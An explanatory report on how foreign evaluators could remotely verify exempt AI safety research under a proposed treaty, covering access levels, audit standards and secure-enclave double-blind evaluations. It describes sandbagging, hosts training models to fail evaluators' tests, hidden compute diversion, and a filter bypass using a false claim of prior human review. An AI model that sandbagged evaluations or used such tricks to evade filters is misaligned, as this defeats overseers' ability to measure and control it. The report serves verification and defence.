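# Remote secured access for foreign AI evaluators as an alternative to resident observers

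## What would it mean to check that exempt safety research is honest?

Remote secured access lets evaluators from another country or an international body examine an AI laboratory's models and records without working inside the laboratory. They connect through a controlled interface, and the laboratory's host state agrees beforehand what they may see. Parties to an international agreement that limits AI development could use this access to verify compliance. Such an agreement would probably still permit some research that closely resembles the work it forbids, and the other parties would want evidence that the permitted work is what its owners claim. The more familiar way to get that evidence is to station a foreign observer in the laboratory.

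No such agreement is in force, but proposals exist. The AI Futures Project, a research group headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, advocates a temporary pause of frontier research by the United States and China, as Semafor reported. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty, with numerical limits, definitions and a procedure for exceptions. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and want a halt, for decades if necessary, until someone can safely build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

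### Why leave safety research out of the ban?

Scher and colleagues measure training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations that a training run takes. Under their Article IV, no state may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and any run above 10²² needs approval and monitoring. Limits on computation alone would soon stop working, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it. By the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, the amount needed falls to about a third each year. Their Article VIII therefore also restricts research on training methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods designed to escape monitoring, and better AI chips.

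An international technical body would sort this restricted research into two classes. Controlled research may continue, but the state where it happens must monitor it and open it to the body's review. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) calls everything else in the restricted field banned research, which must stop. Article IV makes a separate exception for computation. It lets the technical body authorise "specific carveouts for activities such as safety evaluations", and a carve-out may allow a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP under the body's oversight. A large evaluation project might need separate permissions for its computation and its subject.

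Safety research is exempt partly because the halt would otherwise have no planned end. One of the conditions on which Scher and colleagues might lift the restrictions is a strong field of alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend) with a record of solving its problems over many years, and nobody can build that record if the research is illegal. Testing is needed sooner, to show the technical body whether the limit on computation is too high. Scher and colleagues limit computation only because no one can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The models that exist on the day of signature also stay in use, with whatever dangers they bring, so states will want to keep looking for defences.

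Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates the benefit in *Agreements Have a Clock* by modelling a pause agreed between a leading and a following country. In the model, part of the risk comes from training stronger systems and stops during the pause. The rest comes from using systems of a given strength and continues until safety research reduces it. If the two countries also commit to the same amount of safety research and verify it, the modelled chance of catastrophe during a 36-month pause falls from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent. When Gan applies the same proportional cut in risk to a game-theoretic model of the two governments, the period in which the agreement is worth its monitoring cost to both lengthens from 18.9 to 25.5 months. The gain disappears if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27 per cent.

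These results come from an illustrative scenario and depend heavily on the model's assumption that safety research adds nothing to capability. The case for an exemption looks strong for research that fits this assumption, but much real safety research does not fit it.

### How a safety project can serve as cover

To find out whether a model can do something dangerous, a tester has to get the model to do it, or to come as close as is prudent. Testers call this elicitation. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that a serious test of weapons-related ability requires a version of the model that does not refuse the testers' requests. They must also be able to fine-tune it, which means training it further, for instance on specialist texts about chemical or biological weapons. A test that skips these steps may miss abilities that an attacker would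 find, but taking them leaves the testers with a more dangerous model than the one they started with.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) called datasets for evaluating dangerous abilities dual-use because other developers could fine-tune their own models on them. A set of hard questions with expert answers, for example, can be used to train a model as well as test it. The paper also warned that elicitation techniques carry over to similar models, and that a model researchers deliberately make dangerous is a risk even if it is used only for research.

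Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, considered the problem from the perspective of a state that fears helping its competitor. Their example of an elicitation technique is the instruction to "think step by step", which evaluators found valuable and some developers now build into their reasoning models. They add that a good quantitative test of a dangerous ability lets anyone who wants that ability measure their progress towards it. They also argue that evaluation is unlikely to advance the frontier directly, since it measures models and does not improve them. That seems right for scoring but much less convincing for the elicitation that comes before it, and they themselves treat elicitation techniques as particularly sensitive to share.

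Some safety methods outside testing also raise ability directly. Bucknall and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, which improves both safety and performance. In this technique, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model towards the answers that people prefer. *Safetywashing* (2024) reports a related problem with scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on work that people find hard to check. Scores on two tests in that area, GPQA and QuALITY, correlated with general capability at 77.7 and 88.8 per cent respectively. A laboratory could therefore train a generally stronger model and report its higher oversight score as progress in safety, perhaps sincerely.

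The ambiguity is worst in tests of dangerous abilities and in safety methods that also make a model more capable overall. A test of how often a model gives false or biased answers gives a rival very little help, and Bucknall and colleagues think the same is true of most work on shared safety protocols.

Scher and colleagues do not settle which safety research is exempt. Their Article II defines twenty terms but not "safety evaluation", and the head of the technical body decides which activities are safe enough to exempt, subject to a veto by the United States or China. Prompting is a hard case because evaluation research ordinarily improves it. The definition of methods for creating frontier models leaves prompting out, since a prompt does not change a model's parameters. Yet in their commentary on Article XIII, Scher and colleagues want the technical body to watch for new prompting methods,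 because one could make an old model perform much better on some critical measure.

### A declared project: 1,000 chips for 30 days

A laboratory might declare a project to measure whether one of its models, trained before the agreement, would help someone make a biological weapon, and ask to use 1,000 chips for 30 days. The host is the laboratory together with the state that has jurisdiction over it. The evaluator is the foreign or international party that checks the work.

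The figures are illustrative, but they show how much training an exemption could allow. An Nvidia H100, the chip that Scher and colleagues use as their unit, performs up to 989 trillion operations a second, so a thousand of them could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ in thirty days. At half that rate, which Scher and colleagues assume when they estimate training compute, the total is 1.3 × 10²⁴, still above the limit for a new model. DeepSeek-V3, which they place near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning counts towards the limit, though running test questions through a model does not, because it is not training. For models older than the agreement, the ceiling on fine-tuning is only 10²³ FLOP. This project could reach that in a little over two days, and would need an exemption to fine-tune for longer.

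During the month, the laboratory's staff modify one copy of the model so that it no longer refuses dangerous questions. They fine-tune another copy on technical biology to see what a determined attacker could add. They test both on a large set of tasks with different prompts and tools, and specialists grade the answers. They also look for sandbagging, which is when a model scores below its real ability, either because its developer arranged it or because the model does so on its own. They finish with a report, along with two models more dangerous than the original, a graded set of tasks, and notes on which prompts worked best.

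### Five claims

A host that calls this project honest makes five claims, explicitly or implicitly, and could violate almost any one of them while keeping to the rest.

1. The models that the evaluator sees are the models that the project uses. The laboratory already has three versions of one model in play. It could present an older and weaker version while the real experiments use a model that it never declared.

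2. The models' abilities match the declaration. Where an agreement holds computation and algorithms still, a rise in ability suggests that someone has broken the rules, as Scher points out. A host with hidden progress therefore has a motive to make its models look weak.

3. The records are complete and nobody has altered them. A log can be accurate in every line and still leave out two nights on which the chips did something else.

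4. The code, data and compute serve the stated safety question. A small diversion could matter a great deal. Scher cites an analysis by Peter Barnett of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two prominent language models: developers needed fewer than eight H100s, or around 10²¹ FLOP in total, for about half of them. That is less than a thousandth of this project's computation.

5. Results and by-products do not go into prohibited training. The graded biology tasks could become training data for another model, and so could the best answers of the fine-tuned copy. This claim can become false months after the project closes, in a different building.

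The claim about purpose is the hardest to check, because it seems to depend on what the researchers intend. The same fine-tuning code, run on the same biology texts, could be used to test the model or to try to build a more dangerous one. Pre-registration, one of 28 possible mechanisms that Scher catalogues, makes the check easier. The host files a research plan before starting work, and reviewers decide whether the plan falls within the rules. For the biological project, the plan could state how many copies of the model the staff will make, which texts they will train on and how many FLOP each step should take. The evaluator can then compare the work with the plan without having to judge the researchers' motives.

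Scher expects this review mainly to prevent accidents. It also removes an excuse, because if banned research still happens, either the reviewers misjudged the plan or the host bypassed them. Review cannot ensure that the reviewers judge well, and Scher concedes that the later effects of research are inherently hard to predict.

None of the five claims concerns the quality of the science. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* recommends using enough scenarios and large enough groups of participants. A project that fell short on both could be honest and still produce little information about biological weapons.

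### Two ways of checking

An evaluator can check the claims from inside the laboratory or remotely. A resident observer works in the building, like the embedded auditors whom Scher and colleagues would place in projects that are hard to tell from restricted research. A remote evaluator uses the models, evaluation logs and compute records through a controlled connection. Both examine only declared work. Whistleblowers and intelligence services would have to find secret data centres, which Scher considers the most difficult challenge in verifying research restrictions.

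A host might prefer a remote evaluator because a person in the building can see things outside the project. Bucknall and colleagues warn that inspectors in a data centre could learn about the installed hardware, its vulnerabilities and the security systems that protect it. Staff on the biological project may also know things about weapons or national defences that have nothing to do with AI. The host can decide in advance which models and records a remote evaluator can reach. Scher and colleagues allow for this in their Article VII, which permits more automated verification and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites.

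The evaluator's own government may accept the arrangement simply because a host that refuses to admit observers might still agree to a remote connection. Scher describes a similar trade-off in a simpler scheme, where the laboratory keeps records and hands over selected ones on request. He judges this easier to introduce than embedded auditors and probably more palatable, but thinks it provides weaker evidence. Scher and colleagues think the owners of AI chips could probably get around today's remote monitoring, so they would keep inspectors on site or the chips switched off until better tools exist.

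## What can an evaluator see through each kind of remote access?

Remote access to AI models began as a way of serving customers. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) gave that name to controlled use of a model that stays on its developer's machines. His main example was GPT-3, an early language model that approved customers could query over the internet but could not download. He argued that a model file is both information people can copy and a tool they can use, and that a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information. The developer can also monitor users and cut off anyone who breaks the rules, which becomes impossible once the file is public.

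Shevlane worried that users might misuse the model, whereas an evaluator working under an international agreement worries that the developer, who still controls the interface, is breaking the rules.

Since then several groups have classified access by how deep it goes. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, borrow three terms from software testing. With black-box access, an evaluator sees only the model's outputs. Grey-box access adds some of its internal values, and white-box access gives full use of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. They also add their own term, outside-the-box access, for access to documents, code and data about the model.

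### Asking the model questions

The shallowest access is what any customer has. The evaluator types prompts and gets whatever answers the developer's filters let through. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because the answers come from the system under examination and show how it behaves in practice.

For the biological project, an evaluator would learn little through a public interface. The laboratory will never release its two modified copies to customers, and the public version will probably refuse most of the questions that matter. Limits on the number of queries may also leave a tester with too few answers for a statistically significant result, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The public interface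 does offer anonymity. If the original model is on sale, an evaluator with an ordinary account can collect answers that the host has had no chance to tailor and keep them for comparison.

An evaluator can do much more when the host switches the safeguards off. It can then choose among versions of the model, including one never trained to refuse requests. It may also get checkpoints, which are copies saved at different stages of training, and be able to turn the separate filters that screen prompts and answers on or off.

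Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how government testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute received model versions ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded. They could develop an attack on an unprotected version and then refine it against stronger defences. Among other things, they found that a false note saying a human had already reviewed the material could get it past the filter.

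In the biological project, the evaluator could put its own questions to all three versions and compare the scores with the laboratory's. This would be direct evidence of whether the models' abilities match the declaration. Checkpoints from the fine-tuning might also provide a little evidence of its purpose. If the copy supposedly trained on biology texts also became much better at programming, the texts were probably not all biology.

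Casper and colleagues stress that a single query can prove a model has a dangerous ability by drawing out a dangerous answer, but no finite number of failed queries can prove the ability is absent without further assumptions. A host hiding its progress would want to show a low score, so that is the result an evaluator most needs to be sure of, and questioning alone gives it little support.

### Reasoning, probabilities and retraining

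Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer. An evaluator who can read it has a better chance of telling whether a model refused, held back or did not know the answer. This evidence is useful but not decisive. Casper and colleagues point out that the explanations language models give for their answers tend not to match their actual reasoning.

The host can also return the probability that the model assigned to each possible next word, which saves the evaluator many repeat queries. Suppose a model picks the right option in a multiple-choice question 70 per cent of the time. A hundred repeat queries would estimate that rate with a standard error of nearly five percentage points, whereas the model's probabilities give it after one query.

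With fine-tuning access, the evaluator sends in training data and can then use the retrained model, whose weights stay on the host's machines. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training, so fine-tuning is a good way to look for dormant abilities. In the biological project, the evaluator could use it to repeat one of the laboratory's own steps, training a copy on the same texts with the same amount of computation. If that copy came out far more capable than the laboratory's version, the laboratory would need to explain the difference.

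The test's drawbacks are that it leaves another dangerous model on the host's servers and that the exemption would presumably have to cover the evaluator's training as well as the laboratory's.

Researchers define the levels of access differently. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists fine-tuning as outside-the-box. An agreement that promised "grey-box access" without listing the permitted operations would invite a dispute.

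### Looking inside

While a model processes a prompt, each of its artificial neurons takes on a numerical value called an activation. An evaluator with deeper access sends a prompt and receives the activations for the parts of the model it wants to study. The evaluator may also receive gradients, which show how the output would change if a given value changed slightly.

Casper and colleagues illustrate the benefit with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A tester who suspects that a model panders to users' politics could compare thousands of answers and still miss a case. But if a classifier using the model's activations cannot tell whether a user has revealed conservative or liberal views, the model is unlikely to be adapting its answers to those views. Such evidence can support a claim that something is absent, though the methods are still imperfect.

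An evaluator who suspects sandbagging in the biological project would want to examine the model's activations. Charnock and colleagues report that white-box methods have proved the most useful for uncovering harmful behaviour and possible sandbagging in openly published models. But as of January 2026, outside evaluators had not tried them on proprietary models. Hosts have reason to be wary, because some combinations of internal values might let an evaluator reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure in which the developer can object to a particular request and someone else rules on the objection.

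Another method lets the developer keep the internal values to itself. Shevlane suggested that a researcher could send the developer an analysis tool, and the developer would run it on the model and return the results. In a later version, called the flexible query interface, the evaluator first gets full use of a mock model and mock data. It writes and debugs its tests on these, then submits the tests to run on the real model and data.

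Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box access" for any arrangement that lets evaluators run whatever analysis they like without being able to copy the weights. In their comparison, it permits every test of a model that white-box access permits, so in principle holding the weights would not help an evaluator verify anything more. But they consider it an open research problem to design an interface that is both flexible and secure enough.

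The same method works on data. A short program could compare the laboratory's fine-tuning texts with the list in its research plan and return only the number of texts that do not match. That would be good evidence on whether the data serve the stated safety question, and the host would disclose very little. But because the evaluator sees only the number, they have to trust that the host ran the right program on the right files.

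Submitting programs is also a slow way to investigate an unexpected result, because each new idea requires another submission. Casper and colleagues' alternative is a secure research environment at the developer's own site, where evaluators use the weights directly but cannot take them away. An evaluator there could try several analyses in an afternoon. Casper and colleagues compare this arrangement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries who visit nuclear facilities in person. But the evaluator is then in the building, so the host gains little over having a resident observer beyond keeping the evaluator's work in a locked room. To keep access remote, the host would need a locked facility away from the laboratory or hardware with a built-in lock.

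### What the model cannot show

With read-only access to documents and logs, an evaluator can answer questions that no test of a model can. The evaluator searches and reads the host's records in a viewer but cannot save a copy. Brundage and colleagues list records that a company might open, including evaluation logs with prompts, outputs and scoring rules; records of training runs and of how the company allocated its chips; and the emails in which managers approved the work.

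In Casper and colleagues' comparison, even full white-box access, which includes the model's weights, does not let an evaluator check a developer's methods, data or source code. An evaluator given all three versions of the laboratory's model would still not know what the chips did on two missing nights, or whether another team had used the graded biology tasks in its own training. The host's own records might show both, but only as far as the evaluator can trust them.

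A host will hesitate to grant every kind of access at once because, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* says, stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to reproduce the system from scratch.

### Two scales for describing access

In January 2026 two groups combined these forms of access into levels. Charnock and colleagues set out to define the "appropriate" access for outside testers that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for. Their three Access Levels (AL) combine model access, information about the model, and time. Brundage and colleagues wrote about auditing whole companies, and their four AI Assurance Levels (AAL) indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. On both scales, each level builds on the ones below it.

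| Level | Access to models | Documents, records and people | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries; checkpoints; a version without refusal training; chain of thought; switches for filters | Topics included in and excluded from training; the model's specification, instructions and tools; the developer's assertions about its own tests; safeguards and their measured performance | At least 20 business days |
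| AL2 | Fine-tuning on any data; choice of how the model picks words; output probabilities; filter responses | Tool and sampling settings; detailed description of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | All activations and gradients; fine-tuning towards an objective the evaluator sets; full access to filters | Breakdown of training data and how the developer selected it; design of the software around the model; full internal test reports and transcripts; safety datasets; staff access rules | More than 20 business days |
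| AAL-1 | Queries to several versions; chain of thought; raw output scores; switches for filters | Overview of safeguards; signed statements; organisation chart; attestations about training; some interviews | A few weeks to a few months |
| AAL-2 | Grey-box access to key systems; removal of all safeguards | Samples of training and testing logs; compute allocation records; safety arguments; decision records; part of the training data; interviews across departments | Months at least |
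| AAL-3 | White-box access to all models | Detailed logs and compute accounts with cryptographic proof of origin; training data; internal messages on safety; authority to examine any system or decision | Several years |
| AAL-4 | Inspection of weights and of the settings in use | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; several independent teams; short-notice inspections of sites | Continuous |

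Charnock and colleagues expect AL1 to reveal mostly obvious vulnerabilities. Sampling cannot efficiently cover the huge range of possible prompts, and black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. They consider AL2 clearly within companies' reach today and AL3 beyond current practice. They had only public evidence of current practice, so some private arrangements may allow deeper access than they knew.

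At AL1, a foreign evaluator of the biological project would learn roughly how much each version could help with a weapon, and what the laboratory claims about its own tests. AL2 would let the evaluator repeat the fine-tuning. At AL3, the evaluator could look for sandbagging in the activations, read the full transcripts of the laboratory's tests and compare the training data with the plan. None of the three levels includes compute records, so a host could grant AL3 in full and still use half of the thousand chips for something else undetected.

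The assurance levels address honesty more directly, because Brundage and colleagues define them partly by how much deceit an auditor could detect. An AAL-1 audit would miss any intentional concealment, since the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. At that level, the evaluator of the biological project might get a signed assurance that the chips did nothing else, and would have to accept it without checking.

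AAL-2 would allow the evaluator to rerun some of the laboratory's tests and read samples of its logs. That should catch carelessness and cherry-picked results, but the evaluator would still be relying on the samples being representative and the company not actively deceiving anyone. Sampling offers little protection against a brief diversion. An evaluator who examined five of the project's thirty nights at random would have a 69 per cent chance of missing both of the nights that mattered.

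AAL-3 would cover every night, given adequate compute accounting. It also lasts for years and extends to any system in the company, so it is the lowest level at which an evaluator could learn much about whether the project's results were later used in prohibited training. But Brundage and colleagues think a very sceptical party would not rely on it in very high-stakes situations, and a rival state is surely such a party.

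They suggest that verifying cooperation between the United States and China, for example, may require AAL-4, which they call "treaty-grade" and expect to reveal even relatively small hidden training runs. In January 2026 they judged AAL-4 infeasible, but thought it might be possible in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. It includes short-notice inspections of facilities and destructive testing of sample hardware, which can't be done through an interface. By their standard, then, remote access alone would not be enough for a treaty between rivals. An exemption may not require such a strict standard, because AAL-4 applies to everything a company does, and a check on one declared project has less to cover.

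The project's length is also a problem. Its 30 days contain at most 22 weekdays, so AL1's minimum of 20 would take up nearly all of it, and an AAL-2 assessment would outlast it. The host would have to preserve every version and its records after the project ended.

Evaluators have usually had less access. Charnock and colleagues note that outside testers of Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less to test it. According to Brundage and colleagues, as of January 2026 evaluators had rarely if ever seen training data, model internals or even basic documentation of training.

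### Keeping the test from the host

Evaluators also have information to keep secret. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that an evaluation is hard to trust if the developer can see the test. A developer who has the questions can train on them, deliberately or by accident. A developer who knows only the scoring method may still be able to improve the score without changing the property the evaluator wants to measure.

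Bucknall and colleagues draw a comparison with Volkswagen. Software in some of its cars recognised an official emissions test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and made the emission controls less effective outside the test. They doubt that Volkswagen could have done this so precisely without detailed knowledge of the test procedure. An AI developer could cheat more easily, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout. In the biological project, the host could train a model to fail the evaluator's questions but keep the ability for everything else.

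When an evaluator uses an interface on the host's own servers, every prompt passes through those servers, so the host can see the test questions. Some developers promise certain customers that they will not retain data, but it is unclear whether an outsider could verify this. For this reason, ARC-AGI's creators ran OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of questions from their reasoning test and withheld the fully private set. Deeper access can expose more of the test. The flexible query interface, for instance, requires the model's owner to read and approve all of the evaluator's code, which could reveal exactly what the evaluator is looking for.

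The host has a legitimate reason to monitor the evaluator, because it wants to know that the evaluator is staying within the agreed bounds and keeping the host's information secure. Bucknall and colleagues describe a privacy problem that arises when the evaluator needs to know something the model's owner wants to keep private. The problem is mutual if the owner also needs to know something the evaluator wants to keep private.

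Exposing test questions to the host is probably a bigger risk for the evaluator between rival states than in commercial testing. Good questions about biological weapons may reveal what the evaluator's government knows about these weapons, and the host could also use the questions as training data.

One of the two objections Bucknall and colleagues consider is that evaluators should publish their methods so others can judge the quality of the work. They have some sympathy with this, but think an accreditation scheme could provide much of the same assurance, and that evaluators could be more open about less sensitive subjects.

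The other objection is that developers know their models best and can help. After the evaluation group now known as METR tested one of Anthropic's models, staff at Anthropic wrote that they could have helped the group find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about its approach. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give evaluators more access and information, and accept that evaluators will sometimes rediscover what the developer already knew. The case for collaboration is weaker still under an international agreement, because a host with something to hide has no reason to offer good advice.

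An evaluator can protect itself a little by asking all its questions in one short session and never reusing them, because the host would have no time to retrain the model during the session. The host could still recognise where the questions came from and send them to a weaker model.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest more thorough remedies, but none is ready. A neutral intermediary could see both sides' secrets and pass on only what each needs to know, but the host would have to give up some control, and two rival states would have to trust the same third party. Cryptography might one day guarantee that an interface keeps no log of an evaluator's queries, but they knew of no work on this. They also suggest secure enclaves, which are parts of a processor that encrypt the data they are working on. An early demonstration had used an enclave for a test meant to keep each side's secrets from the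 other, but it could only run a benchmark and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator.

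## How can a secure enclave let two parties test a model without showing each other their secrets?

An evaluator that tests a model on the host's servers exposes its questions to the host, but a host will almost never hand over the weights instead. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write that they know of no developer that has given an outside evaluator a frontier model's weights so that the evaluator could keep a benchmark secret. A secure enclave lets both sides load their secrets into the same protected machine and get back only the kind of result they agreed on beforehand.

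Enclaves come from cloud computing, where a customer rents a computer that somebody else owns. The owner could read the customer's data, or run a different program from the one the customer asked for and send back false results. Trask and colleagues call protection against the first risk "privacy" and against the second "veracity". An enclave gives the customer strong grounds to believe it has both, as long as the computer's owner and the chip's manufacturer do not collude.

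### From a secret in the chip to a signed report

The manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses these to derive a private key, which it uses to sign statements, and a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for every public key, so a customer in another country can tell a genuine chip's signature from a forgery. If the secret numbers leak, or if the manufacturer mishandles the keys it uses to sign the certificates, none of the later steps can be trusted.

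Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The chip destroys this key when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts anything it writes to disk. Someone who removed the memory and read it would find only encrypted data, although a host that owns the machine can try more sophisticated attacks.

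Encryption does not show the customer which program is using the data, so the machine also measures each piece of software as it loads, by computing a hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes. The firmware loads first, then the core of the operating system, the program that starts other programs, the software that runs packaged applications, and finally the application itself. Each layer measures the next before handing over control, so if someone has altered a layer, the one before it will record a hash that differs from the expected one. The chip collects the hashes in a signed report of what software is running, called an attestation.

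Someone could cheat by saving the attestation report from an honest session and presenting it later, when the machine is running something else. To prevent this, the customer sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, and accepts only a report that includes it. They could also present a real enclave's report but direct the customer's data to another machine. The enclave therefore creates a new pair of keys when it starts and puts the public key in its report. The customer uses that key to set up an encrypted connection that only that enclave can decrypt.

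The customer still has to know what software a hash stands for. Developers make this possible with reproducible builds, publishing the source code and compiling it in a way that always produces an identical file. Anyone can then rebuild the software, calculate its hash and compare it with the one in the attestation. A customer without the skills to do this can rely on someone else's rebuild, and a single honest rebuilder can expose a substituted version.

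The chip's lowest-level software is closed, so nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild it. Trask and colleagues consider this acceptable because customers already rely on the manufacturer to vouch for the signatures. The software is also the same for every user of the chip, which makes it hard for a machine's owner to use it against one particular customer.

Before sending any data, the customer checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer's certificate, that the nonce is correct and that every measurement matches. If any check fails, the customer sends nothing. When several parties use one enclave, each runs these checks itself, so none has to accept another's verdict.

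An accurate attestation can still describe unsafe software. If the software allowed remote login, for instance, an administrator could log in after the chip had signed the attestation and change the program. Operating systems for enclaves therefore disable remote login, along with the keyboard and screen. An attestation also covers only what the machine measured. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an enclave service that loaded some of its settings after the measurement, which would have let a malicious insider add code without changing the hash.

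The assumption about collusion is harder to accept between rival states than between companies. Intel, AMD and Nvidia, whose chips the trials below used, are all American. A Chinese evaluator testing an American laboratory's model would have to believe that none of these companies would secretly help the US government, and so would a Chinese laboratory before loading its weights into an enclave.

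*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) suggests running the same test on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that each party can choose which attestation to trust. This makes a false result harder to pass off, but a flaw in any one of the enclaves could expose the secrets. An evaluator mainly worried about false results would probably want several makes of enclave, while a host mainly worried about its weights would probably want only one.

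### Building a joint test

An ordinary enclave protects one customer from the machine's owner, but a joint test has two customers who also need protection from each other. Trask and colleagues illustrate this with a classic puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which is richer without disclosing their bank balances. The millionaires agree on a short open-source program that takes both balances, names the richer person and deletes everything. One of them starts an enclave with this program, and both check the attestation and then enter their balances.

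The millionaires can read every line of the program before they use it, but in a model test some of the code is secret. The host's inference code, which runs the model, reveals details of the model's design, and the evaluator's grading code may reveal what the evaluator is looking for. But if either side approves code it can't read, that code might copy that side's secrets out of the enclave.

Trask and colleagues get round this by breaking the code into very small parts. A language model's inference code consists largely of elementary operations, such as adding two lists of numbers, which come from public software libraries. The host only wants to hide how it combines them. It can therefore redact parts of its code, as long as a checking tool confirms that the redacted parts use only operations on an agreed allowlist, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator never learns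 how the model works, but it knows that the hidden code can't leak the evaluator's questions. The evaluator can redact its own grading code on similar terms.

OpenMined is a non-profit that develops PySyft, an open-source program for working on data that its owner keeps private. For the biological project, a joint test using OpenMined's software would go roughly as follows.

1. The host prepares the weights and inference code of one of its three model versions. The evaluator prepares its questions and grading code.
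2. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
3. Both sides request an attestation and check it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions to develop it on, much as in the flexible query interface. The host might supply a tiny, useless model that accepts the same inputs as the real one, and the evaluator might supply harmless questions in the right format.
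5. Both sides upload their real files and their code, with any redactions.
6. Each side reads the other's code, checks the tool's confirmation that the redacted parts keep to the allowlist, and approves or rejects the test.
7. If both approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whoever they agreed should have it. It then shuts down.

A host that started the enclave could stop a test it expected to go badly. But it could not see the model's answers, so it would have to decide without knowing how the test was going.

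The two sides also have to agree on how much the result may contain. An allowlist controls where code can send data, but a dishonest evaluator might try to hide pieces of the weights in a very long list of "scores". In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the test code outputs a single aggregated result, which leaves little room to hide anything. But an evaluator who sees only a total score cannot tell whether the model refused a question, misunderstood it or did not know the answer.

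The design also creates a lasting record. The enclave signs a statement linking the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data, and publishes it in a public log. If the host later claimed that the score belonged to a different version of the biological model, the evaluator could compare the hashes. The signed statement cannot show that the laboratory uses the version it supplied for the test.

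### The 2024 trial: GPT-2 and five rows of biology

OpenMined first tried the procedure between two organisations in 2024, with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute). Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe a deliberately small test in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for the institute's secret questions.

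Each organisation kept its files on its own servers, alongside mock versions that anyone writing test code could inspect. The enclave ran on a computer in Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100. Microsoft and Nvidia each provided a service to verify the attestation. A researcher wrote the evaluation code against the mock files and submitted it with rules on how the enclave could use the real files. Both organisations reviewed and signed the code, and only the researcher received the results.

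Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files into the enclave, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of this. People spent the rest, about 96 per cent of the time, deciding what to run and whether to allow it.

The participants also found that the process exposed them to a lot of technical detail. They wanted something like the lock icon in a web browser, which shows that a connection is secure without making the user examine its certificates.

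The trial showed that two organisations could complete the approval process together. It was much weaker evidence that either would trust an enclave with something valuable, because both the model and the questions were public. The researcher could also see GPT-2's whole architecture, meaning the arrangement of its parts. This did not matter for GPT-2, but developers usually keep the architecture of their best models secret.

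### The 2026 trials: Gemini and unused prompts

Two years later, Google DeepMind put one of its proprietary models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, into an enclave. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced the results of the collaboration on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Google had described the model in 2025 as the fastest and cheapest in its Gemini 2.5 family. Its weights were secret, but it was a small and fairly old model by August 2026.

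The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), headed by Miles Brundage, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, carried out the first evaluation. It used prompts from a reserve that MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces AI benchmarks, keeps for its AILuminate safety test. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then carried out a second evaluation, using its own private prompts to try to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

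The enclave for AVERI's test ran in Google's cloud on a computer with an Intel processor and one 80-gigabyte H100. Google sent in the weights, while AVERI sent in encrypted prompts and decrypted the answers it got back. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see Gemini's weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

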